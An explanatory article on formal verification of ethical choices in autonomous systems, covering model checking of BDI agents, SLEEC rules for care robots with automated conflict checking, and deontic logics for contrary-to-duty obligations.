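# Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems

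## What it means to verify an ethical choice

Machine ethics is the field of building machines that consider right and wrong when they act. An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects its own actions without a human deciding each one. Some do this by consulting explicit ethical rules. One branch of machine ethics uses formal verification to prove mathematically that such a system follows the rules its designers gave it.

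Suppose an unmanned aircraft is low on fuel and has to land within minutes. It can reach four sites, taken from an emergency landing described in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024): an empty field, an empty public road, a field crossed by power lines, and a field with people in it. A proof can establish that, whichever of these sites are available, the software picks one that its rules rank as least bad. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) proves a result of this sort, that its agent chooses the most ethical plan available, "to the best of its beliefs". No proof about the aircraft's choice could establish that nobody will get hurt, since a gust of wind or a person whom the cameras missed can spoil any landing. Nor could a proof establish that people matter more than power lines, which is a moral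 judgement.

### Machines that consult ethical rules

Most machines act without weighing one harm against another. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor distinguished four kinds of ethical agent, and the field still uses his categories. An ethical impact agent has good or bad effects, as a digital watch does when it gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, like a cash machine that checks the balance and hands out the right amount, or a cockpit alarm that warns pilots when the ground is near. An explicit ethical agent works out what to do in a given situation from general principles, even when they conflict. A full ethical agent does this and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as a normal adult human does. Moor recommended that research aim for explicit agents, because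 they are sophisticated enough to matter but not so sophisticated that they might never exist. Czyszczoń (2025) reassessed the categories' value to regulators in light of the European Union's AI Act.

In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) accepted that implicit and explicit ethical agents may sometimes differ only in degree, and that one machine can belong to more than one category. Aircraft software, for example, can be both implicit and explicit. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues built a prototype and assumed that its ordinary flight plans were ethical by default, because formal verification had already shown that they matched the Rules of the Air, the code that pilots must follow. The software reasons explicitly about ethics only when no such plan is available, or when the aircraft has tried one and it does not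 seem to be working.

In *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*, Dennis and Slavkovik argue that an implicit agent is preferable wherever it is sufficient, because designers can evaluate its moral choices during construction and give assurances about them. Explicit reasoning becomes the only option when the setting is too unpredictable or complex for anyone to settle every case beforehand. As Dennis and Fisher point out, an explicit agent is not a full moral agent, so whoever develops or deploys it remains responsible for ensuring that its reasoning is ethical.

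Such an agent can get its principles through top-down or bottom-up design. In top-down design, the designers choose an ethical theory or a set of rules and write a decision procedure around it, as in the aircraft's ranking of landing sites. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) takes the term "top-down" from the work of Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen. In bottom-up design, the machine learns to separate right from wrong, for example from rewards or cases. A system called GenEth, for instance, extracts a general principle of preference from pairs of actions that ethicists have compared.

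Charisi and colleagues doubt that bottom-up design avoids the choice of a moral theory. Somebody still has to decide which features of the data the learning process will use. A system that learns from the consequences of actions, with no data on motives, has much of a moral theory built in before training begins. Top-down design requires programmers to write out in a formal language whatever common sense the rules rely on, but it has a clear advantage for verification because proofs can be applied to explicit rules. Dennis and Fisher note that existing techniques also apply when a system learns its ethics but stores the result as explicit rules. When the system doesn't store such rules, they concede that formal verification may be beyond present abilities, and developers have to rely on testing.

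### Two routes to a proof

Formal verification needs a model M, which describes the system in enough detail to determine every way it can run, and a property φ, stated in logic. The goal is to show that φ holds on every possible run of M, which is written M ⊨ φ and read "M satisfies φ".

Fisher and Dennis, in *Verifiable Autonomy*, a set of tutorial slides, use a program small enough to check by hand. It picks a whole number x at random from 1 to 4. As long as x is not 2, the program adds 1 if x is too small and subtracts 1 if x is too large. At 2 it stops. The model has four states, one for each value of x, and four runs:

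- 2
- 1, 2
- 3, 2
- 4, 3, 2

Temporal logic expresses properties of runs by adding operators for time to ordinary logic. The operator □ means "always", at this moment and every later one, and ◊ means "eventually", at this moment or some later one. So ◊(x = 2) means that x eventually has the value 2, which is true in all four runs. The property □(x ≠ 3) is false of the program because x has the value 3 at some point in two of the runs.

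Model checking gets these answers by automatically searching for a run that violates the property. For ◊(x = 2), the tool looks for a run on which x is never 2, checks every possibility, finds none, and reports that the property holds. For □(x ≠ 3), it finds a run such as 4, 3, 2 and returns it as a counterexample, which is often the most useful thing a failed check can give an engineer. The tool can also handle endless runs. If a coding error made the program add 1 at x = 3, a run could go 3, 4, 3, 4 forever. Because there are only four states, any endless run must revisit a state, so the tool can detect the loop and report it.

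Theorem proving replaces the search with an argument. A formula S describes the system, and the prover derives S ⇒ φ from axioms, written ⊢ S ⇒ φ, while a computer checks each step. For the toy program, S lists the possible starting values and the effect of each step. The proof uses the distance between x and 2, a whole number that falls by one at every step before the program stops. Since the distance cannot fall below zero, it must eventually reach zero, at which point x is 2.

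This argument works just as well if x can start at any whole number, because it doesn't depend on the number 4. There would then be infinitely many states, and a state-by-state search would never finish. However, the argument requires someone to think of measuring the distance. Model checking needs no such insight, but the number of states doubles with every additional yes-or-no fact in the model, so thirty independent facts already give more than a billion combinations.

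Researchers use both theorem proving and model checking to verify ethical properties. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes how Priya and Rao used a logic of time and obligation, with automated theorem proving, to analyze a loan-prediction system and COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. It also describes work by Ghosh and Smith, who classify actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden and apply model checking to an unmanned aircraft.

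### Agents with beliefs, desires and intentions

The toy program has no reasons for its actions, but reasons matter in an ethical choice. A pilot who lands on a person hidden by a hedge has acted differently, ethically, from a pilot who saw the person and landed anyway. In *Verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) wanted proofs that could tell an accidental danger from a deliberate one, so they needed agents whose reasons are explicit in the program.

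The usual choice is a BDI (belief-desire-intention) agent. Beliefs are the agent's information about itself and its surroundings, and they may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are its long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. All three are data structures, and using these names doesn't imply that the agent has a mind. Plans connect them, and in a typical BDI language a programmer supplies the plans. In one of Fisher, Dennis and Webster's examples, an agent has the goal of eating and believes that it has money but no food. Following the plan for that case, the agent sets a new goal of getting to the shop, buys food, sets the goal of getting home, eats, and adds the belief that it has eaten.

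Once beliefs are entries in a program, logic can refer to them. The operator B(agent, p) is true when p is among the agent's beliefs, whether or not p is true in the world. Fisher, Dennis and Webster verified this property of a robot searching for survivors after an earthquake:

□( B(searcher, can_leave) ⇒ B(searcher, found) ∨ B(searcher, area_empty) )

The formula means that whenever the robot believes it can leave the area, it believes either that it has found a human or that the area is empty. This property holds even if its sensors miss someone under the rubble, because it concerns the robot's decision given its information. Similar operators cover goals, intentions and actions. They can be used to state the central requirement of this work, that an agent never intends a course of action that it believes will lead to something bad.

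A BDI agent rarely controls a whole machine. In the hybrid architecture common in aircraft, satellites and robots, the agent is the top layer and makes discrete choices, such as which site to land at. A continuous control system below it turns each choice into movement, and the sensors, motors and other hardware form the bottom layer. On an aircraft, the autopilot can fly to a destination by itself once the agent has chosen one. The agent becomes involved again only if the destination changes or something unexpected happens, such as a fault.

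Proofs focus on the agent partly because it is small enough to verify. Control systems deal with continuous quantities and a huge, possibly infinite, range of situations. The agent mostly relies on the control system to alert it when a value passes a threshold, rather than on exact sensor readings, so it moves among discrete states. A model checker can therefore examine what the agent chooses under every combination of incoming perceptions, without assuming anything about how the world behaves. A proof about outcomes would need a model of the world, and no such model is exact. Fisher, Dennis and Webster rely on mathematical analysis, simulation and testing for the lower layers, and the results can serve as assumptions in a proof about the agent.

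In their satellite example, they verified that if the agent believes the satellite is off its path, it will form an intention to return. Nobody can prove that the satellite will stay on its path, because gas venting from a broken fuel line may knock it off. Checking whether the manoeuvre works requires a separate analysis of the path planner. One of the failed verification attempts exposed a bug in which a message arriving during a correction could leave the satellite attempting to move to two places at once.

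A guarantee that an agent tries to avoid harm may seem weak, and much depends on whether the agent's beliefs are accurate. Fisher, Dennis and Webster defend it by comparing the agent with a human pilot. The safety argument for a crewed aircraft generally assumes only that the pilot, given the right information and equipment, will act to keep the aircraft safe. An agent's choices can be inspected in a way that a pilot's cannot.

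Standard model checking works on a constructed model, which may differ from the program. Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF) avoids this problem by checking the agent program itself. It is part of MCAPL, a framework that also includes a toolkit for implementing agent languages in Java. As Fisher and Dennis explain, the underlying tool, Java PathFinder, runs a program on a modified virtual machine that records every choice and backtracks to try the alternatives, while a monitor checks for any sequence that would violate the property. AJPF adds the operators for beliefs, goals and intentions. According to *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), the benefit is that AJPF checks the code the agent will run in operation, and does so offline, so the agent is not slowed down. The check takes minutes or hours, whereas tools that work on separate models take seconds.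 The agent's surroundings are also still a model, since the researcher decides which perceptions the agent can receive.

### Following the rules and having the right rules

Suppose AJPF has confirmed that the aircraft's agent always picks a site that its ethical policy ranks as least bad. The policy is an ordered list of harms to avoid. If two entries were swapped so that damaging property counted as worse than harming people, the check would still succeed. With no empty field in reach, the aircraft would then land among people to avoid damaging the road.

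Verification establishes that a system meets its stated requirements, and validation establishes that those requirements are what people want. For Dennis and Fisher, the two questions are whether we have implemented the system correctly and whether we have implemented the correct system. Charisi and colleagues add that validation often has to satisfy people outside the project, such as regulators who uphold ethical standards or customers who must live with the machine.

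A model checker can help with both verification and validation. To check the mechanism, Dennis and Fisher prove that an agent selects a bad option only when the alternatives are no better under its own policy. To check the policy, they take a scenario in which the right answer seems plain and write that answer as a property, such as that the aircraft lands on a public road only if no empty field is available. A property requiring the aircraft to land among people only when it has no other site would fail for the swapped policy, and the engineer could see from the counterexample which choice went wrong.

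The method can test a policy only against scenarios where people agree on the right choice. In the best-known trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. People do not generally agree on what to do, and small changes in how the case is presented shift their views. A model checker can still confirm that a machine follows its policy in such a case, but it cannot test the policy itself because there is no agreed answer to write down as φ.

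## Writing ethical rules precisely and checking them for conflicts

A model checker can only verify properties stated in logic, and "respect the patient's autonomy" is too vague to be stated that way. People first have to decide what a care robot should do in specific situations, such as when a patient has fallen but refuses help. SLEEC rules are one way to write down these decisions. They are short conditional instructions that cover social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements. Lawyers and ethicists can read them, and software can check them for contradictions before any robot follows them.

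### From principles to rules

Townsend, Paterson and Arvind (2022) introduced the method for deriving these rules in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*. Their running example is a nursing-home robot that can open the curtains.

Ethicists, lawyers, engineers, regulators and future users first agree on the principles that matter where the robot will operate. In a care setting, these might be autonomy (people decide for themselves), beneficence (do good), non-maleficence (do no harm) and privacy.

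The group then lists the robot's capabilities, meaning what it can sense or do. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, give two reasons for doing this early. Some capabilities create ethical problems, such as a camera that raises privacy concerns. Others are needed to meet an ethical demand. For example, if a robot can recognise that a patient is unwell, the duty of care means it also needs a way to call for help.

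A rule is needed wherever a capability of the system affects a principle. Opening the curtains affects autonomy, because the user has asked for it, and privacy, because people outside may see in. No sensor can detect autonomy itself, so the group chooses a proxy, something observable that stands in for the principle. Calinescu and colleagues take their examples from ALMI, a prototype robot that helps people with mild impairments at home. Its proxy for autonomy is the user's assent, which it detects through voice recognition.

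At each of these meeting points, the group writes a default rule, such as "when the user tells the robot to open the curtains, the robot opens them". They then ask when the default would violate another principle, and add exceptions. For example, if the resident is undressed, the robot keeps the curtains closed and explains why. If the undressed resident is also highly distressed, the robot opens the curtains. The group keeps revising until nobody raises a new concern.

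A robot can apply an exception only if it can tell when the exception holds. For the curtains rule, the robot must therefore be able to recognise whether a person is undressed or distressed. This probably requires a camera, which raises the question of privacy again. Calinescu and colleagues recommend stopping the project if no combination of capabilities and rules works, and they consider cancelling it for this reason a good outcome.

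*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a humanoid robot that helps diabetic patients with exercise and diet in a rehabilitation centre. The researchers wrote nine rules and interviewed four academics about them. The reviewers generally found the rules correct and effective, though one reviewer prompted a new rule for patients who complain of tiredness. They disagreed about why the robot should withhold a patient's data without consent. One saw a legal requirement, and two saw respect for autonomy. All four worked in areas related to computer science and had already published on SLEEC rules, so their approval is weak evidence of what patients or nurses would want.

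### The form and meaning of a SLEEC rule

A SLEEC rule has a trigger, a response and any number of exceptions. One of ALMI's rules reads:

when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes unless userOccupied then RemindLater

Capitalized names are events, which happen at a moment, and lowercase names are measures, which are facts the robot can look up when it needs them. "Within" sets a deadline, and "otherwise" introduces a fallback if the deadline is missed. For example, De Sanctis and colleagues have their robot gently wake a sleeping patient for a meal within five minutes, and otherwise alert a nurse. A response can also be a prohibition that lasts for a set time.

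The hardest word to define is "unless". *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2023) translates "φ unless ψ" as ¬ψ ⇒ φ, where ¬ means "not". This formula requires φ when ψ is false and leaves open what happens when ψ is true. The paper's example is "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome", which seems to imply that Ana stays away if she is in Rome. That implication isn't part of the meaning, because the speaker can add "and if she is in Rome she may still attend remotely" without contradiction. Similarly, the rule "open the curtains unless the user is undressed" doesn't forbid a robot to open them when the user is undressed. To forbid that, the rule's author has to add "in which case" and an alternative response χ, which adds a second formula, ψ ⇒ χ.

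With two or more exceptions, the meaning depends on where the brackets go. Write C₀ for the condition that triggers the rule, O₀ for the default response, and C₁, C₂ and so on for the exceptions, with responses O₁, O₂ and so on. Troquard and colleagues put each exception inside the one before it:

if C₀ then (O₀, unless C₁ in which case (O₁, unless C₂ in which case O₂))

This gives three formulas, in which ∧ means "and":

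- C₀ ∧ ¬C₁ ⇒ O₀
- C₀ ∧ C₁ ∧ ¬C₂ ⇒ O₁
- C₀ ∧ C₁ ∧ C₂ ⇒ O₂

An exception therefore counts only if every earlier exception also holds. In a footnote, Troquard and colleagues mention another bracketing, in which each exception applies to everything written before it. The last true exception in the list then determines the response.

The choice of bracketing makes no difference for the curtains rule. The two bracketings could disagree only about a resident who is distressed but dressed, and under both the robot opens the curtains for that resident. Someone who tested a semantics only on this example would not notice that there is a choice of bracketing.

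### The exercise rule, case by case

The choice does matter for a rule that De Sanctis and colleagues wrote for training sessions. In slightly simplified wording:

- If the patient is not exercising, show the next exercise after 1 minute,
- unless the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, in which case encourage the patient,
- unless the robot has already encouraged the patient, in which case ask through the screen how the patient wants to go on,
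- unless the patient has physical problems resulting from the exercises, in which case announce that the session is suspended and alert the nurse.

De Sanctis and colleagues adopt the nested semantics. The table gives the response for all eight combinations of the three exceptions, assuming it is training time and the patient is not exercising. The last column shows the result of the alternative bracketing.

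| Too few repetitions | Already encouraged | Physical problem | Nested exceptions | Last true exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | show next exercise | show next exercise |
| yes | no | no | encourage | encourage |
| yes | yes | no | ask the patient | ask the patient |
| yes | yes | yes | suspend, alert nurse | suspend, alert nurse |
| no | yes | no | show next exercise | ask the patient |
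| yes | no | yes | encourage | suspend, alert nurse |
| no | yes | yes | show next exercise | suspend, alert nurse |
| no | no | yes | show next exercise | suspend, alert nurse |

The first four rows show the progression a reader of the rule probably imagines: a patient falls short, gets encouragement, still falls short, and turns out to be hurt. In the last row, only the third exception holds. The patient has done every repetition without needing encouragement, but now has a painful knee. Because the first exception is false, the nested semantics never reaches the third, so the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. The executable version of the rule gives the same answer because it tests for missing repetitions first.

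De Sanctis and colleagues say they deliberately made the robot consider physical problems only after it has tried encouragement, so that it avoids unnecessary interruptions and can tell a lack of motivation from a physical problem. They add that the robot's ordinary mission software, outside the SLEEC rules, should deal with severe physical problems.

That explanation covers only some of the table. It is most convincing for a patient who stops early, who may be reluctant to continue. Even then, the third exception is true only if the robot has already registered a physical problem. A patient who has finished every repetition has shown no lack of motivation. De Sanctis and colleagues also say in plain language that the third exception applies to any physical problem during the exercises, and this description fits the last column better than their semantics does. So they intended the order,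 but they probably did not want every result it produces. Their 750 test runs could not show whether they did, because the expected answers came from the same semantics.

Calinescu and colleagues define the language differently. When one or more exceptions are true, the agent performs the response attached to the "outermost" true exception. If "outermost" means the last in the list, the agent calls the nurse under their definition. A team moving a rule from one tool to another would therefore need to check each tool's semantics as well as the rule's text.

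The robot's mealtime rule has the same structure. By default, the robot reminds a patient who is not ready to eat. The exceptions cover, in order, a patient who is asleep, one in the dreaming stage of sleep, and one at risk of hypoglycaemia, for whom the robot alerts the nurse. Under the nested semantics, a patient who is awake and at risk of hypoglycaemia gets only the reminder.

If a designer fixes the exercise rule by adding a separate rule that suspends the session whenever there is a physical problem, they must also restrict the default to patients without physical problems. Otherwise, the patient with the painful knee would trigger both rules, and the robot would have to suspend the session and show the next exercise. Such interactions are easy to miss when checking rules by hand, especially in a set of thirty.

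### Checking a set of rules automatically

The simplest fault is a pair of rules that nobody could follow together. This pair comes from Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*:

- when OpenCurtainRequest then OpenCurtain within 30 minutes unless underDressed
- when OpenCurtainRequest then not OpenCurtain within 40 minutes

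Whenever a dressed person makes the request, the robot must break one of the two rules. Most conflicts are less obvious because they depend on timing. ALMI had these two rules:

- If the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- If a person is lying on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case make no such call for 4 minutes.

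Suppose someone falls, refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later. The first rule requires a call by the third minute after the fall, and the second forbids one until the fourth. (Calinescu and colleagues print four minutes in the rule but three in their explanation; the rules can conflict with either number.) They suggest shortening the ban to one minute. This removes the contradiction but weakens the protection of autonomy, because after that minute neither rule stops the robot from calling for help against the person's wishes, even if there is no fire.

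*Specification and Validation of Normative Rules for Autonomous Agents* (Getir Yaman, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for finding pairs of rules that conflict or are redundant. As Calinescu and colleagues describe it, the method translates each rule into tock-CSP, a version of the process algebra CSP (communicating sequential processes). A process algebra is a notation for describing a system as processes that perform events and interact with one another, and tock-CSP includes an event called "tock" that marks the passing of one unit of time. A model checker called FDR then compares the rules two at a time. It reports a conflict if no robot could always obey both rules, and a redundancy if obeying one always means obeying the other.

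In a later journal article (2025), Calinescu and colleagues extend the approach from checking the rules to checking a robot's design against them. They illustrate this with a design in which ALMI finishes its current task before it responds to an emergency. The tool returns a sequence of events in which the robot is fetching ingredients when the user falls. Five tocks pass before the robot calls for help, although the rule allows only four minutes.

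Comparing rules in pairs misses some faults. Suppose the robot must signal at once when a dressed person asks for the curtains, and must open them within 20 minutes of signalling. Together these rules make the 30-minute curtains rule redundant, but neither does so alone. Feng and colleagues therefore examine all the rules at once.

Their method translates the rules into first-order logic, which can make statements about every object of a kind or about the existence of one. Each event becomes an object with a time attached. The 30-minute rule then becomes:

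∀ request r: ¬underDressed at r.time ⇒ ∃ opening o: r.time ≤ o.time ≤ r.time + 30

In words, whenever a request is made while the user is dressed, the curtains are opened within 30 minutes. A program called a satisfiability checker then searches for a trace, which is a timed record of events and measures, that makes a set of formulas true. Each of four searches checks for a different kind of fault.

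| Fault | Trace the checker looks for | There is a fault if |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | one that triggers the rule and breaks no rule in the set | none exists |
| Redundancy | one that obeys all the other rules and breaks this one | none exists |
| Over-restriction | one that obeys every rule and includes behaviour the system needs | none exists |
| Insufficiency | one that obeys every rule and includes behaviour people want to prevent | one exists |

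The ALMI rule about falls is over-restrictive. It bans an emergency call unless the person assents, so the robot could never call for help for someone unconscious, who cannot assent. Calinescu and colleagues repair the rule by applying the ban only to a person who is responsive and doesn't assent. The robot then needs a new capability to tell whether the person is responsive, which it could do by asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a response.

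Insufficiency is a gap in the rules. The 30-minute curtains rule on its own is insufficient because it does not prevent the robot from opening the curtains while a person is undressed. The checker can find this gap only if somebody has listed that behaviour as a concern.

The search also helps people repair the fault. When no trace exists, the checker proves this, and the tool highlights the parts of the rules that the proof depends on. When a trace reveals a gap, the tool prints the trace as an example of what could go wrong.

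Conflicts that arise only in certain situations need a more complicated search than the one in the table. The tool has to find a possible history after which every continuation breaks some rule. Feng and colleagues look for cases in which prohibitions cover the entire period available for a required response, as in the smoke-alarm example. Any conflict this search reports is real, but it misses conflicts that take other forms, so finding none does not prove that the rules are free of conflicts.

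Computing time could also become a problem in principle. Troquard and colleagues proved that deciding whether a set of SLEEC rules implies a given obligation is coNP-complete, even without deadlines. Every known algorithm for such a problem takes exponential time in the worst case. The rule sets written so far are small enough for this not to matter.

### Faults in nine sets of rules

Feng and colleagues tried their tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, on nine case studies, which had between 15 and 39 rules each and 233 in total. The systems included a robot called ALMI that helps people dress, a drone that detects tree disease, and software that monitors the attention of drivers in partly automated cars. Eight people wrote the rules: an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers. Each analysis took less than a minute on a laptop.

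| Kind of fault | Number found |
|---|---|
| Conflict every time the rule applies | 0 |
| Conflict in particular situations | 20 |
| Redundancy | 8 |
| Over-restriction | 2 |
| Insufficiency | 38 |

These figures add up to 68, but the paper's abstract gives 62. The writers had reviewed the rules by hand before the test, which probably explains why no rule was impossible to follow in every situation. The review had missed the 20 conflicts. Each involved two or three rules and depended on particular values of two or three of the 20 to 33 measures, so a reader would have had to imagine an unusual combination of circumstances to notice it. The driver-monitoring system accounted for eight of the conflicts and both over-restrictions.

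More than half of the faults were gaps, and every case study had at least one. The tool also reported six gaps that the writers dismissed as spurious, because the concerns behind them were too vague. Deciding which gaps were genuine took real discussion, for example about whether letting patients disconnect their health sensors is bad. Adding a rule was the most common repair (60%), followed by refining an existing one (23%).

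The evaluation is limited because all the rule writers were co-authors of the paper, although they worked separately from the people who built the tool, and no control group debugged the rules without it. The writers believed that using the tool instead of the manual review would have saved them at least ten hours, but nobody measured this. In *LEGOS-SLEEC*, Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025) later improved the interface and the explanations of faults, and tried the new version with four people from different disciplines.

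### Language models as drafters and debuggers

Most of the work with language models concerns rules that people have already written. One use is to supply common knowledge that a logic tool lacks. A satisfiability checker treats OpenDoor and CloseDoor as unrelated names, so a robot could do both at once unless someone adds a formula that forbids it. De Sanctis and colleagues wrote that formula by hand. In *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, Feng, Marsso and Getir Yaman (2024) used language models to extract relations between the terms in a set of rules, so that the consistency check could take those relations into account.

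Language models can also help explain conflicts between rules. When FDR finds a conflict, it outputs a sequence of events that few lawyers or ethicists can interpret. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) presents SLEEC-LLM, which uses a language model to explain these counterexamples in ordinary language. FDR still detects the conflict formally, but the explanation is not formally checked, so a misleading one could lead people to repair the wrong clause.

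In their 2026 survey, Calinescu and colleagues likewise describe a language model as an aid to debugging and resolving faults, and they assign the task of deriving rules to ethicists, lawyers, users and other stakeholders. No one yet seems to have published a test of how well language models draft SLEEC rules from scratch, so there is little evidence that they can take over this work.

A team could still run a model's drafts and repairs through the same automatic checks as any other rules. Those checks would catch a contradiction but could easily pass a bad repair. In the smoke-alarm example, a model could remove the conflict by deleting the exception for people who refuse help. The rules would then be consistent, but the robot would call the emergency services even if the person on the floor refused. The check for insufficiency would flag this only if someone had listed calling against a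 person's wishes as a concern.

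## Choosing a logic for obligations

A SLEEC rule translates into a statement about what a robot does, such as "the robot calls for help within two minutes of a smoke alarm." If the robot fails to call, the statement is false, and the rule doesn't specify what the robot should do next. People, however, can reason that a nurse who forgot a patient's medicine still ought to have brought it and now ought to tell the doctor. A logic that supports this reasoning must allow "the robot ought to call" and "the robot does not call" to be true together.

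Temporal operators don't express obligations, because "the robot eventually calls" is a claim about what happens rather than what ought to happen. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) argues that temporal logic alone is inappropriate for reasoning about the obligations of autonomous systems. Deontic logic adds operators for what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden.

### Standard deontic logic

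The oldest widely used system has three operators. Op means that p ought to be the case, Pp that p is permitted, and Fp that p is forbidden. The first is enough to define the other two:

- Fp = O¬p
- Pp = ¬O¬p

The operators are defined using possible worlds, which are complete descriptions of how things might be. A model assigns each world w one or more ideal worlds, where everything is as it should be from the standpoint of w. Op is true at w if p is true in all of these ideal worlds, and Pp is true at w if p is true in at least one. Op does not imply p, because w need not be one of its own ideal worlds.

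Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019), in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, give two axioms that the system adds to ordinary logic:

- K: O(p ⇒ q) ⇒ (Op ⇒ Oq)
- D: ¬(Op ∧ O¬p)

Under axiom K, if p is obligatory and it is obligatory that p implies q, then q is obligatory. Axiom D rules out conflicting obligations, because p and ¬p cannot both be true in an ideal world. The necessitation rule makes every theorem obligatory.

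### Duties that arise from broken duties

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle about a man who ought to go and help his neighbours but doesn't go. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming, and if he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them.

A hospital delivery robot can be in the same position. Let g mean that the robot brings a patient's medicine, and t that it tells the patient it is on its way. The robot has missed the delivery because of a scheduling error. A designer might write:

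1. Og (it ought to bring the medicine)
2. O(g ⇒ t) (it ought to be that if it brings the medicine, it tells the patient)
3. ¬g ⇒ O¬t (if it does not bring the medicine, it ought not to tell the patient)
4. ¬g (it does not bring the medicine)

Nothing is wrong with these four sentences in English. In standard deontic logic, they lead to a contradiction:

5. Og ⇒ Ot (from 2, by K)
6. Ot (from 1 and 5)
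7. O¬t (from 3 and 4)
8. Ot ∧ O¬t, which contradicts D

Lines 2 and 3 put the O in different places. Writing them the same way removes the contradiction, but one of the designer's four sentences then follows from the others, whereas in English all four are independent. If line 2 becomes g ⇒ Ot, it follows from line 4 alone, since an implication with a false condition is true. If line 3 becomes O(¬g ⇒ ¬t), it follows from line 1, because ¬g ⇒ ¬t is true in any world where g is true.

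Logicians call a duty like the one in line 3 a contrary-to-duty obligation. Robots need many of them, because much of what a careful designer specifies is what to do after something has gone wrong. They also occur in law. Benzmüller and colleagues use the European Union's data protection regulation as a case study because it imposes further duties on organisations that have processed data unlawfully.

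### Duties that conflict

The smoke-alarm rules for the home robot ALMI cause a more direct failure. At one point, the fire rule requires a call to the emergency services and the rule about refused help forbids it. If c means that the robot calls, the rules give both Oc and O¬c. Together these contradict axiom D, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction.

Dropping axiom D is not enough to fix this. Let q be any statement at all:

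1. Oc
2. O¬c
3. c ⇒ (¬c ⇒ q) (a theorem of ordinary logic)
4. O(c ⇒ (¬c ⇒ q)) (from 3, by necessitation)
5. O(¬c ⇒ q) (from 1 and 4, by K)
6. Oq (from 2 and 5, by K)

So the robot ought to do everything, including turning on the gas, and ought also to refrain from everything. A theorem prover given the conflicting rules as premises can prove that the robot ought never to injure anyone. It can also prove the opposite, but a team that checked only the first claim would think it had succeeded. Verification teams therefore have to check the rules for conflicts before proving anything from them.

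### Conditional obligation

One repair replaces O with a two-place operator, O(p/q), which means that p ought to be the case given q. Logicians call such systems dyadic. Benzmüller and colleagues describe one of them, Lennart Åqvist's system E, in which a model ranks worlds from better to worse. O(p/q) is true if p holds in all the best of the worlds where q holds.

This ranking, best first, fits the delivery robot:

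1. It brings the medicine and tells the patient.
2. It brings the medicine without telling the patient.
3. It does not bring the medicine and says nothing.
4. It does not bring the medicine but says it is coming.

The first world is the best overall, so without any condition the robot ought to bring the medicine and tell the patient. The third is the best of the worlds where it doesn't bring the medicine, so O(¬t/¬g) is true and the robot ought to stay silent in that case. The two obligations don't contradict each other because they have different conditions.

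System E also handles exceptions. A robot can have a duty to open the curtains when asked, and a duty to keep them closed when the person asking is undressed. In standard deontic logic, an undressed person's request would trigger both duties.

The drawback is that facts no longer trigger obligations automatically. In system E, O(¬t/¬g) and the fact ¬g don't imply that the robot has an unconditional obligation to stay silent. If they did, Chisholm's contradiction would return. The programmer therefore has to decide which facts go after the slash. Putting ¬g there has an odd result because O(q/q) is an axiom of system E: given that the robot doesn't bring the medicine, it ought not to bring it. This makes sense only if O(p/q) describes the best that can still happen once q is fixed. A robot that should apologise for a missed delivery would need to record the broken duty separately.

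System E does not resolve direct conflicts either. If O(c/q) and O(¬c/q) are both true, everything is obligatory given q, though obligations under other conditions may be unaffected. José Carmo and Andrew Jones proposed a different dyadic logic for contrary-to-duty cases. Bjørn Kjos-Hanssen pointed out a limitation in it, and Carmo and Jones published a revised version in 2022.

### Reasoning from explicit rules

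Other repairs start from a list of rules instead of a ranking of worlds. In defeasible deontic logic, a rule's conclusion holds only by default, and a stronger rule can defeat it. If the designer ranks the fire rule above the rule about refused help, the robot has a duty to call and no duty to refrain. If neither rule is stronger, the usual versions of the logic draw neither conclusion. The robot then has no duty either way, but nothing absurd follows.

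Rules of this kind take little computation and resemble the clauses of a legal code. However, someone has to rank them, which is an ethical judgement. Adding a rule can also invalidate earlier conclusions, so a proof about the old set may not hold for the new one.

Input/output logic, which David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre developed, treats a rule as a pair (a, b), meaning "if a, then b is obligatory". Facts go in and obligations come out. The delivery robot has three rules, in which ⊤ stands for a condition that is always true:

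- (⊤, g)
- (g, t)
- (¬g, ¬t)

The simplest version takes the facts, finds every rule whose condition follows from them, and outputs those rules' conclusions along with their logical consequences. Given the fact ¬g, it applies the first and third rules and outputs g and ¬t. A stronger version lets outputs be used as inputs. Then g triggers the second rule, which outputs t, and the contradiction returns. To prevent this, Makinson and van der Torre added a constraint that removes rules until the output is consistent with the facts. For the robot, the first rule must be removed, which leaves only ¬t.

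The table compares the verdicts after the robot has failed to bring the medicine.

| Logic | Should it say it is coming? | Does it still have a duty to deliver? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deontic logic | contradiction | contradiction |
| Dyadic logic, given the missed delivery | no | no |
| Defeasible logic, with rules triggered by facts | no | yes |
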